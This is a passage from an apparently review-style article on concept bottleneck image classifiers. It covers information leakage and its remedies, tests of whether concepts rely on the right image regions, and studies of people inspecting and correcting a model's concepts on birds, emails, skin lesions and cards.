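With λ = 0.01, the joint model almost never predicted all 112 concepts correctly but still identified 82.1% of the birds. Havasi and colleagues attribute this to leakage, though a label predictor's tolerance for a few wrong values could also explain it. The corrections are better evidence of leakage. As the program supplied true concepts, accuracy rose for the hard models but fell for the sequential and joint models with graded values, which still misidentified birds when they had every true concept.

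The last row also needs careful reading, because with class-level labels a model that recognises the species can fill in all 112 values from the species alone. The two figures in that row are almost equal, as one would expect if the model did this. Sequential prediction is also slower to train. By the training times that Havasi and colleagues report, their bird model took about five times as long as the ones with graded values.

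For incomplete lists, they added a side channel of 100 unlabelled yes-or-no units. A completeness score measures how much of the available information about the label is in the named concepts:

completeness = I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X),

where X is the picture. A score of 1 means that the picture adds nothing to the concepts, and a low score warns that the model depends on the unlabelled units. Users who need a prediction based only on named concepts can turn the side channel off. Corrections remained effective in their tests, even for models that had labels for only some of the concepts.

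### Penalising what the picture adds

The training penalty of Galliamov and colleagues, which made their models more accurate, is also meant to reduce leakage. Their objective is to maximise

I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − β × I(X; C),

where Z is the network's internal description of the picture and C is the concept values. The model gains from concept values that preserve its internal description and help to predict the label, and loses according to how much they reveal about the picture. The weight β sets the price.

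On birds, the gain was largest for the hard model with independent training, whose species accuracy rose from 64.4% to 69.1% while its concept accuracy fell from 95.6% to 95.2%. Galliamov and colleagues also report substantially less leakage and more effective corrections. Higher species accuracy alone is not evidence of either improvement, because leakage also raises accuracy.

The penalty also doesn't always remove a code like the one for the three black-winged species. That code adds 1.58 bits to each of the three terms, so the model gains 2 × 1.58 and loses 1.58 × β. Under this objective, keeping the code is worthwhile whenever β is below 2. A detail of the picture that doesn't help with the label adds nothing to the second term, so keeping it stops being worthwhile once β is above 1. The penalty therefore works best against details of that kind.

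### Corrections on unfamiliar pictures

Leakage can do harm even after a person has corrected every concept. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added black and white specks to test pictures, like the noise from a faulty camera. A person could still recognise the concepts in such a picture and correct the model.

In a basic concept bottleneck model, setting "black wing" to "present" passes the same number to the label predictor for every picture. Once all the concepts are correct, noise in the picture can no longer affect the label, so accuracy was the same on noisy and clean pictures. In a concept embedding model, noise can still affect the label, because a correction only chooses between two lists of numbers that the model has computed from the noisy picture. Even with every concept corrected, these models were much less accurate on noisy pictures than on clean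 ones. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

Their own design, MixCEM, splits each list into a fixed part, which is the same for all pictures, and a part that depends on the picture:

list = fixed part + (1 − H(p)) × picture-dependent part.

H(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, of the concept's predicted probability p. At p = 0.95 it is 0.29, so the model keeps 71% of the picture-dependent part. At p = 0.5 it is 1, and only the fixed part remains. This helps on noisy pictures, where concept predictions are less certain and the model therefore uses less of the picture-dependent part. Training also penalises wrong labels predicted from the fixed parts alone.

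Corrections made MixCEM up to about 48% more accurate than a concept embedding model on noisy animal pictures with an incomplete concept list. The two designs were equally accurate, at about 74.5%, on clean bird pictures with a short concept list.

Noise remained a serious problem when people didn't correct the concepts. With specks on 5% of the pixels, MixCEM identified 29.7% of the birds and the concept embedding model 24.1%. MixCEM's protection also depends on the model being uncertain, so most of the harmful information stays if the model is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar picture. People also can't correct a concept when the picture is too damaged to make out.

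### Why an incomplete list may need leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, who led that work, has since argued in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that researchers are wrong to try to eliminate leakage altogether. If the list for an animal classifier lacks "scales", concept values that carry no extra information may not be enough to recognise a reptile. Most real lists have gaps like this, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. With such a list, a model without leakage classifies images inaccurately however well it predicts the concepts, and few people will use it.

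The paper proposes an acceptable form, "benign leakage", in which the extra information must cover what the concept list lacks and be separate from the part of the representation that a correction changes. The "black wing" code fails the second condition because a single number holds both the concept and the code, so any correction erases the code. A concept embedding or a side channel has room to store the two separately.

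To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss:

total loss = usual loss + λ_int × (label loss after correcting every concept).

The model does well on this term only if its label predictor uses the corrected values and gets the missing information elsewhere. In one test, a bird model had 22 named concepts and 500 unlabelled numbers, so it could easily predict labels without using the concepts. Corrections helped this model only when the new term was included.

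This model was 73.3% accurate before corrections, compared with 47.6% for an independent model restricted to the 22 concepts, and its concept predictions were about as good. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.31 of their five largest weights, compared with 4.45 for two independent models trained from different random starting points. Without the new term, the average was only 2.01. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why anyone should call the restricted model interpretable and not the leaky one, when both use the concepts in nearly the same way.

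The leaky model is clearly better for people who want to correct the model and get an accurate label, but it helps less if they want to know why it chose a species. Its advantage of almost 26 percentage points comes from information that none of the 22 names describes, and 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage can't explain more when its list is incomplete. That is fair as long as the user knows the explanation is partial. The paper accepts that models may learn misleading shortcuts through leakage, but treats this as a general problem of neural networks.

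### Mapping where a concept comes from

A concept value can encode no extra information and still be based on the wrong part of the image. Margeloiu and colleagues checked the bird models for this using saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an output. One of their three methods, integrated gradients, gradually changes an image of random noise into the photograph and adds up how much each pixel's change moves the concept value.

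The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and none of the three methods produced a map for "leg colour" that highlighted the leg. This was true of both the joint and the independent model, although both had predicted the concepts correctly in all the pictures shown. Independent training did well in the knee test, but it evidently doesn't make a model use the right part of the picture.

These maps are weak evidence on their own. Margeloiu and colleagues themselves suspected that existing saliency methods might be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks. More generally, Bénard and colleagues note that a map shows where a network is sensitive but not what it detects there. Detectors of black wings and striped wings could produce the same map. Each map also describes a single prediction, so a few convincing examples can't establish how a concept works across the dataset.

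### Changing the wrong part of the picture

A more direct test is to change the picture and see whether the concept value changes. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) began with artificial pictures containing up to eight shapes, each a triangle or a square. The concepts gave the shape at each position. The shapes were independent, so knowing one gave no clue to the others.

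All their models predicted these concepts perfectly. The researchers then left one shape untouched and searched for the changes elsewhere in the picture that most altered its concept value. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes moved the value by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. Stopping the training early, penalising large weights and training on deliberately altered pictures did not solve the problem without reducing accuracy. The result shows that a detector can score perfectly on ordinary pictures and still respond to the wrong region, although an optimiser designed these changes and similar ones may never occur by accident.

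Raman and colleagues used a milder test on real photographs from CUB and COCO. They covered either the part that a concept describes or an unrelated part, and measured the average change in the concept's value. COCO is a collection of everyday scenes, where the concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons.

| Pictures and model | Right part covered | Unrelated part covered |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, basic model | 0.113 | 0.107 |
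| Birds, concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Birds, label-free model | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Scenes, basic model | 0.144 | 0.095 |

The averages are small partly because most concepts are absent whether or not anything is covered, so the comparison between the columns matters more than their size. In the bird images, covering the tail affected the tail concepts hardly more than covering something else did. In one example, the model still predicted the colour of a covered tail, presumably from the body and head.

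This behaviour improves a model's score on the bird labels, because they include features that a photograph doesn't show. In COCO, a concept records whether an object is in that particular scene, which may be why the difference between the columns is larger there.

### Concepts that occur together

Park notes that birds with a black crown usually also have a black throat and black underparts. If the crown and throat match in 97% of photographs, a "black throat" detector that uses only the crown will be right 97% of the time. A detector that uses the throat and makes as many mistakes will have the same concept accuracy. The difference appears with a bird such as the common tern, which has a black crown and a white throat. Farhadi and colleagues had the same problem in 2009, when their wheel classifier learned to detect metal.

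Raman and colleagues derived a limit on how wrong such a detector can be. Suppose that the model predicts some concepts perfectly, and that s of their possible values serve as clues to the throat's colour. Each clue applies to at least a share β of the pictures, and when it applies, it is wrong at most a share α of the time. Some detector that uses only the clues then has an error of at most

α + (1 − β)ˢ.

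With five clues, each applying to half the pictures and wrong 2% of the time, the limit is 0.02 + 0.5⁵, or about 5%. The second term is the chance that no clue applies, provided the clues occur independently. If a black crown and black underparts always appear together, the second clue adds nothing to the first.

More varied training pictures help because they contain more exceptions to the usual combinations of concepts. Raman and colleagues measured how much a concept's predicted value could differ between pictures that shared its true value but differed in other ways. The differences shrank as they trained models on more combinations of concepts. CUB is poorly suited to this remedy because its class-level labels allow few combinations.

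Remedies for leakage don't address the separate problem of co-occurring concepts. A hard model can correctly predict 1 for "black throat" using only the bird's crown. That value leaks no extra information, but a reader will think the model has detected a black throat.

### Tying concepts to visible examples

*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) describes a model meant to let people check what a concept means. The model cuts the picture into parts and compares each part with learned examples, called prototypes. Each prototype has an image and a list of concept probabilities, and a part inherits the concepts of the prototypes it resembles.

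Suppose a bird's head has a similarity score of 2 to one prototype and 0 to another. The model converts these scores into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the prototypes have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for "black throat", the prediction is 0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.1, or about 0.80. The model rounds this to "present" before passing it on. Rounding also guards against leakage through graded values.

A person can look through a table of all the prototypes and check whether each image shows the concepts listed beside it. The model recomputes each prototype's internal description from its image, so the description can't contain anything that the image lacks. Halfway through training, the program also replaces every prototype with the most similar part of a real training image.

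The table also lets a developer make corrections that affect more than one picture, by changing a prototype's concepts, deleting a prototype that shows only background, or adding a new one. Colamonaco and colleagues report that their models predict labels about as well as the best existing concept bottleneck models, and respond better to corrections. However, the design needs a segmentation model to cut up the pictures, which may require extra labels.

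Because the model covers everything outside a part before examining it, the background can't influence that part's concepts. But features within the part still can. If a part contains the whole head, the model can infer the throat's colour from the crown, and a common tern might match a prototype with a black crown and a black throat. A developer could then find the prototype responsible and add a tern's head to the table, with "black throat" marked as absent.

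## Studies with people who inspect and correct concepts

When researchers simulate corrections, the program already has the recorded value of every concept. A person has to look at the picture, notice a wrong value, decide that it is worth changing, and then judge whether to believe the new label. Few studies have tested whether people do this. In the largest described here, which appeared only in September 2026, Bogani and colleagues tested 705 people, 342 on photographs of birds and the rest on emails.

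### Two sparrows and six concepts

The bird task was to tell Le Conte's sparrow from the Savannah sparrow, two species that few participants were likely to know. Participants looked at three example photographs of each species, then classified ten new ones without finding out whether they were right.

Each participant got no help, the model's label, the label with six predicted concepts, or the label with concepts that the participant could edit. Three concepts indicated Le Conte's sparrow (a warm-coloured eyebrow, a warm-coloured chest and plain sides), and three indicated the Savannah sparrow (a crested head, a white throat and a striped chest). Each concept had a box, which was blue if the model had detected the concept and grey otherwise. In the editable version, clicking a box switched the concept on or off, and the model recomputed the label.

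The model was right about eight of each participant's ten photographs, so anyone who always copied it would score 80%. Bogani and colleagues used only photographs that showed all the relevant parts of the bird, and they checked the concepts in them by hand. This avoided cases such as a bird seen from behind, where nobody can verify the recorded belly colour.

| Help | All photographs | Model's label right | Model's label wrong |
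|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label only | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Label and concepts | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 89% | 60% |

The figures marked "about" follow from the other two columns, and rounding could shift them by up to five points.

Participants who saw concepts, whether or not they could edit them, were more accurate than those without help, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. Those who saw only the label were not clearly more accurate than the unaided group. But neither group that saw concepts was clearly more accurate than the label-only group, so the experiment does not establish how much the concepts added to the label.

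All of the improvement came from photographs that the model labelled correctly. On those it mislabelled, participants with any kind of help seem to have done worse than those without it, as would happen if they relied too much on the model. None of these differences was statistically significant after Bogani and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, though the one for visible concepts came close. Each person saw only two mislabelled photographs, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

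In the email study, by contrast, seeing the model's concepts helped people. The 363 participants judged whether messages were fraudulent, with help from a model that used concepts such as "time pressure". When the model was wrong, participants who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its label. Editing the concepts did not improve accuracy further. Many people already feel able to judge an email, and whether a message applies time pressure is partly a matter of opinion.

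### Who edited the concepts

Participants who could edit the sparrow model's concept values changed 33% of the wrong ones and only 5% of the right ones. They classified 88% of the photographs correctly when they had edited at least one concept, and 79% when they had edited none.

However, 30 of the 86 participants in this group never edited anything. When Bogani and colleagues excluded them, the group's accuracy rose from 83% to 86%, a barely significant improvement over the label-only group's 79% (p = 0.049). The remaining participants were also significantly more accurate than the label-only group on photographs that the model had labelled correctly (p = 0.031). With everyone included, participants who could edit concepts never clearly outperformed those who saw only the label.

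However, people chose whether to edit, so those who did may have been more careful. The label-only group still included its careless members because their behaviour did not identify them. The averages imply that the 30 non-editors were right about 77% of the time, nine points less than the editors. If the label-only group had a similar mix of people, leaving out its less careful third would raise its accuracy to about 82%. The editors' lead would then be four points, the same as in the full sample.

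Bogani and colleagues accept that self-selection may explain part of the result. They doubt that it explains everything, because leaving out the non-editors did not bring a comparable improvement in the email study. But their supplementary tables show improvement in both studies. Relative to unaided participants, the odds of a right answer rose from 1.98 to 2.69 times for birds, an increase of 36%, and from 1.65 to 2.04 times for emails, an increase of 24%. The difference between these increases is small and gives their argument weak support. Careful people may also gain more from their care when the task is unfamiliar.

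Comparing photographs within the group that edited gives better evidence that editing helps. These participants' odds of a right answer were almost three times as high on the photographs they edited as on the others. A person's general diligence can't easily explain this difference. But attention varies from one photograph to the next, and people may edit most readily when the bird's features are easy to see. An experiment that told a randomly chosen group of participants to check every concept would separate these explanations.

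Bogani and colleagues excluded 209 of the 551 people they recruited for the bird study, mostly for failing attention checks. Of the 196 who failed a check, 130 were in the unaided group, perhaps because they had less reason to read the text on the screen where the checks appeared. The unaided people who remained may therefore have been unusually attentive, which would make the study understate the benefit of help. After the first 400 people, the researchers stopped assigning participants entirely at random in order to keep the groups balanced, but analysing only those 400 gave the same results.

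### Confidence and trust

Participants who could edit concepts were more confident in their answers than those who had no help, with median ratings of 4 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 6. Overall trust in the model, measured with eight questions after the task, did not differ significantly between the groups that had help.

Only one of the eight questions showed a difference, the one asking whether the system could do the task better than a human novice. The median rating was 4 out of 7 among people who had edited concepts and 5 among those who had seen only the label. The same question produced the only difference in the email study. Correcting a concept such as "striped chest" shows people a mistake the model has made, and they have little way of finding out how it fails if they see only labels and get no feedback.

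Seeing a wrong concept can also make people reject a correct label. In an exploratory analysis of photographs that the model had labelled correctly, Bogani and colleagues found that each additional wrong concept was associated with lower odds of a correct answer among participants who could only read the concepts, but not among those who could edit them. The difference between the two groups was just significant (p = 0.042), but neither trend was clear on its own, and none of these photographs had more than two wrong concepts.

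### Skin doctors and a card game

Furby and colleagues had already run two smaller studies. In the first, 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology looked at ten photographs from SkinCon and decided whether each showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. All saw the model's label and its concepts, and could change each concept with a slider. Some also saw saliency maps. The model was right about seven of the ten.

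The researchers measured the doctors' accuracy and how often the doctors agreed with the model, treating agreement as a sign of trust. These measures can differ, since a doctor who always copied this model would agree with it 100% of the time but be right 70% of the time. The doctors agreed with the model's first label 77.5% of the time and were right 78.3% of the time. Because there were only two possible diagnoses, these figures imply that the doctors accepted roughly nine in ten of the model's right labels and about half of its wrong ones.

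When doctors left the concepts alone, they agreed with the model's first label 81.8% of the time. When they changed a concept, they agreed 65.6% of the time, close to the model's true accuracy of 70%. Furby and colleagues infer that changing concepts helped doctors trust the model about as much as its accuracy warranted. But doctors who already doubt a label have more reason to change the concepts, so the disagreement may have come before the changes. The seven doctors who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the five who didn't.

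The study had no group that worked without the model or saw only its label, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done just as well alone.

In the second study, 104 people, most of them university staff or students, played Blackjack from pictures of cards. The concepts included the total of the player's cards and the dealer's first card, and the label was the best move according to a strategy guide. Furby and colleagues used two models. One was 98.9% accurate, and the other was only 81.3% accurate because they had trained it on aces and sevens with a different design from those in the game. They divided the players into eight groups of 13. The table leaves out the groups that also saw saliency maps.

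| What players saw | Accuracy with the better model | Accuracy with the worse model |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Label and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Sliders available but not used | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Sliders used | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Players who saw concepts did better than those who saw only the label (p = 0.042), but this was a test for improvement only. Testing for a difference in either direction would roughly double the p-value, to about 0.08. Using the sliders made no significant difference overall. It seems to have helped with the worse model, but the last two rows split groups of 13 by what the players chose to do, so each figure comes from only a few people. Each player also played one game without the model, always first, so practice could account for any later improvement.

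Agreement with the model again followed a different pattern from accuracy. It was 86.7% when players had moved a slider and 77.1% when they had not. However, the higher figure counts a match with any label the model displayed while players adjusted the sliders. Players who had already settled on a move could adjust the sliders until the model recommended it, which would count as agreement. Players matched the model's first label about 77% of the time in both cases.

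### Better concepts without better labels

Furby and colleagues also repeated Koh's correction test with the values that people had entered. In most cases, the doctors' changes made the concepts match the dermatologists' labels more closely. But the labels that the model recomputed from the new values were usually no more accurate than before, and often less accurate. Labels improved consistently only for the worse Blackjack model.

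One reason is that the model gave little weight to the concepts people changed. In the dermatology study, 44 of the 93 changes switched a concept from present to absent or the reverse, but only 14 of the 93 altered the label. Suppose a simpler model predicts melanoma when its score is positive, and gives a photograph of a melanoma a score of −1. A doctor correctly marks three missing signs as present, and each adds 0.2. The concepts are now more accurate, but the score is −0.4, so the label is still wrong. Furby and colleagues suspect that people and models rely on different concepts to reach a diagnosis.

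Many changes were also not meant as corrections. The researchers classed a change as exploratory if the person altered the same concept more than once or chose a value between 0.1 and 0.9. By that rule, 45 of the doctors' 93 changes and 160 of the card players' 243 were exploratory. Someone who drags "plaque" to 0.5 to see what happens is inspecting the model, so there is no reason to expect the change to improve the label. Bogani and colleagues criticise sliders that allow such values because it is hard to say what half a plaque means. In their own study, a concept could only be on or off.

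The doctors could gain little from correcting concepts in the skin data in any case. Shin and colleagues had found that a SkinCon model still made many errors after a program corrected all 22 concepts, and the doctors changed only two or three concepts in each photograph they edited. The better Blackjack model left almost nothing to correct, so a change was more likely to introduce an error than to remove one.

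### How many concepts people will check

Bogani and colleagues limited the sparrow model to six concepts, drawing on *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* by Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), who measured what happens as the list of concepts grows. They recruited 125 people on Mechanical Turk to look at photographs of scenes such as bedrooms. Most participants had a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked the ones they could see. A program then added up the weights of the marked concepts to score each of four kinds of scene. The other participants saw example photographs instead of concepts.

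| Concepts listed | Median time per photograph | Share of present concepts that people found | Model's label recovered from their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |

People took longer and missed more when there were more concepts. Even at their pace on the longest list, about 1.4 seconds per concept, they would need more than two and a half minutes per photograph to go through the 112 bird concepts.

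The last column can usefully be compared with simulated corrections. Ramaswamy and colleagues chose only photographs for which the recorded concepts gave the same label as the model, so a program using the recorded values would have scored 100%. With values from people, the score was about 64%. People who saw example photographs but no concepts guessed the model's label 60.0% of the time and needed only 11.6 seconds.

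Participants then saw how often explanations of five different lengths matched the model, and chose the length they preferred. Most (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64.

The study tested explanations of an ordinary scene classifier. Its participants filled in every concept from scratch, which is more work than looking for mistakes in a model's predictions. But people shown predictions might accept values they would not have chosen themselves. Still, the results suggest that a bird model with 112 concepts needs some way of picking out the few worth checking.

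### When a person is unsure

Even with a short list, people can't always tell whether a concept is present. For *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, 89 people each answered questions about all 28 concept groups for two birds. If they thought a wing might be black or brown, they could select both colours and drag a bar to show how likely each was. The researchers' models had misclassified about half of the photographs.

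Most people gave probabilities that were reasonable on average, partly because many options obviously deserved zero, such as "purple" for a brown bird. A few people's estimates were very poor. But people tended to give unlikely options too little probability and likely ones too much. The researchers suggest that people saved effort by leaving out the less plausible options and rounding near-certainty up to 100%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to everyone, because the researchers took the right answers from labels for whole classes rather than individual images.

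The researchers then entered these answers as corrections. Some changed a wrong species to the right one, while others changed a right species to a wrong one. An honest answer can cause such an error in the two-concept blackbird model. Suppose the model gives a red-winged blackbird 0.9 for the red wing patch and 0.6 for the yellow head. The score is 2.7 − 2.4 + 0.5 = 0.8, and the label is right. If a person who can't make out the wing enters 0.5 to indicate uncertainty, the score falls to 1.5 − 2.4 + 0.5 = −0.4, and the label changes to yellow-headed.

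The person meant "I don't know", but the answer lowered the model's estimate. A program that weighs answers as evidence, like the 2014 bird-identification system, could leave the estimate unchanged.

Confidence ratings given in words raise a similar problem. The workers who labelled CUB could say that they were "probably" right, and researchers have to decide what probability to assign to that rating. In these experiments, the choice sometimes greatly changed the corrected model's accuracy.

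### Deciding when to ask

A model could also learn when a person's answer is likely to be better than its own. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the model a third option for each concept. It can predict "present", predict "absent" or defer to a person. It can defer the final label in the same way. The aim is to keep the total of these costs low:

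cost of predicting = chance that the model is wrong

cost of deferring = chance that the person is wrong + λ

Here λ is the penalty for using a person's time. Suppose the model is wrong about a bird's belly pattern 20% of the time and λ is 0.1. It should defer to a person who is wrong 5% of the time, because 0.05 + 0.1 is less than 0.2, but not to someone who is wrong 15% of the time. The model learns when to defer by training on examples of people's answers, so it can adapt to what a particular person is good at.

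Pugnana and colleagues tested the method on bird images, using simulated people who always knew the species but made mistakes about concepts at rates based on the CUB workers' confidence ratings. When the penalty for deferring was low, the model left the species to these simulated people and accuracy was almost perfect, which gives no information about concepts. When the penalty was higher, a model that could defer concepts was no more accurate than one that couldn't. Accuracy on the concepts levelled off at about 95%.

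Saralajew and colleagues found that workers' answers matched the class-level labels only about 82% of the time, while a typical bird model matches them about 95% of the time. Any experiment that treats those labels as the truth will count a worker's answer as wrong when it differs from the label, even if it describes the photograph correctly.

In one example, the model deferred five concepts for a sparrow, and the answers corrected the label. The concepts concerned underparts behind blades of grass, a barely visible back and a bill of unclear shape. Pugnana and colleagues present this as the model deferring where it needs help. But a real person might also struggle to see these features, as with the questions that Chauhan and colleagues' program selected.

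### Correction in everyday use

A limited search of research papers, including medical ones, found no field trial or clinical trial in which people corrected a concept bottleneck model's concepts as part of their normal work. Medical papers still often present correction as a benefit to doctors. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* calls it a key advantage of these models. In *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust*, a program acted as the clinician and replaced every predicted concept with its recorded value. The paper reports that this made the diagnosis of skin lesions more accurate on every dataset tested, and takes the result as evidence of the value of human supervision in the clinic.

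Trials of this kind should be feasible. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound*, researchers have already tested decision support for breast ultrasound prospectively, on patients who arrived after the study began.

The closest evidence from clinicians concerns explanations in general. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, nine sonographers and one junior obstetric doctor estimated the stage of pregnancy from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days without help, 15.7 days with a model's predictions, and 14.3 days with both predictions and explanations. The improvement from adding explanations could easily be due to chance, but ten people are too few to rule out a modest benefit. Similarly, in the sparrow study, going from no help to a label made a larger difference than going from a label to concepts.

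### Why recorded values help more than people do

In the sparrow study, the model was right on about 81% of 59 test photographs of the two species when it used its own predicted concepts, and on 100% when it used the recorded ones. Participants who could edit the concepts were right 83% of the time on a selection of 20 photographs.

The perfect score was guaranteed because, with class-level labels, the six recorded concepts identify the species. A participant, however, saw a particular bird, which might not match the concepts listed for its species.

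Participants also saw each concept only as a blue or grey box, while the model's label predictor received a value between −1 and 1. Suppose the score for a Savannah sparrow is the value for "striped chest" minus the value for "warm-coloured chest". A Savannah sparrow with faint stripes and an unusually warm-coloured chest gets values of 0.1 and 0.8, so its score is −0.7 and the model predicts Le Conte's sparrow. Both boxes are blue and correct, so a careful participant has nothing to change. A simulated correction would replace the values with the species' values of 1 and −1, and the score would be 2.

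Clicking could only reverse a value, so a participant who agreed that the chest was striped had no way to raise 0.1 to 1.

Bogani and colleagues also reworded the concepts to make them easier to understand, but two of the new names described something else. The model had learned "brown crown" from CUB's labels, but participants saw it as "crested head", with an explanation that a crest is a small tuft of feathers. A concept about the colour of the nape, the back of the neck, became one about the eyebrow. Someone who correctly switched off "crested head" on a bird without a crest was therefore marking the crown as not brown in the label predictor's input.

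The model's concept predictions were poor. When it detected "brown crown" in a test photograph, the species' label agreed only half the time. Participants changed only a third of the wrong values, and even those who made edits must have left about half of them unchanged. If a label depends on two wrong values and a person corrects each half the time, they will correct both in only about a quarter of cases.

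Participants also made the final choice of species, regardless of the model's updated label. They could correct a concept and still distrust the new label, much as novices in the 2014 bird-identification study answered questions well but then picked the wrong sparrow. They could also reject a wrong label without correcting any concepts. Simulated corrections leave out this second possibility, so they don't measure any benefit of just reading the concepts. In the sparrow study, participants who could only read the concepts were right 82% of the time, one percentage point less than those who could edit them.
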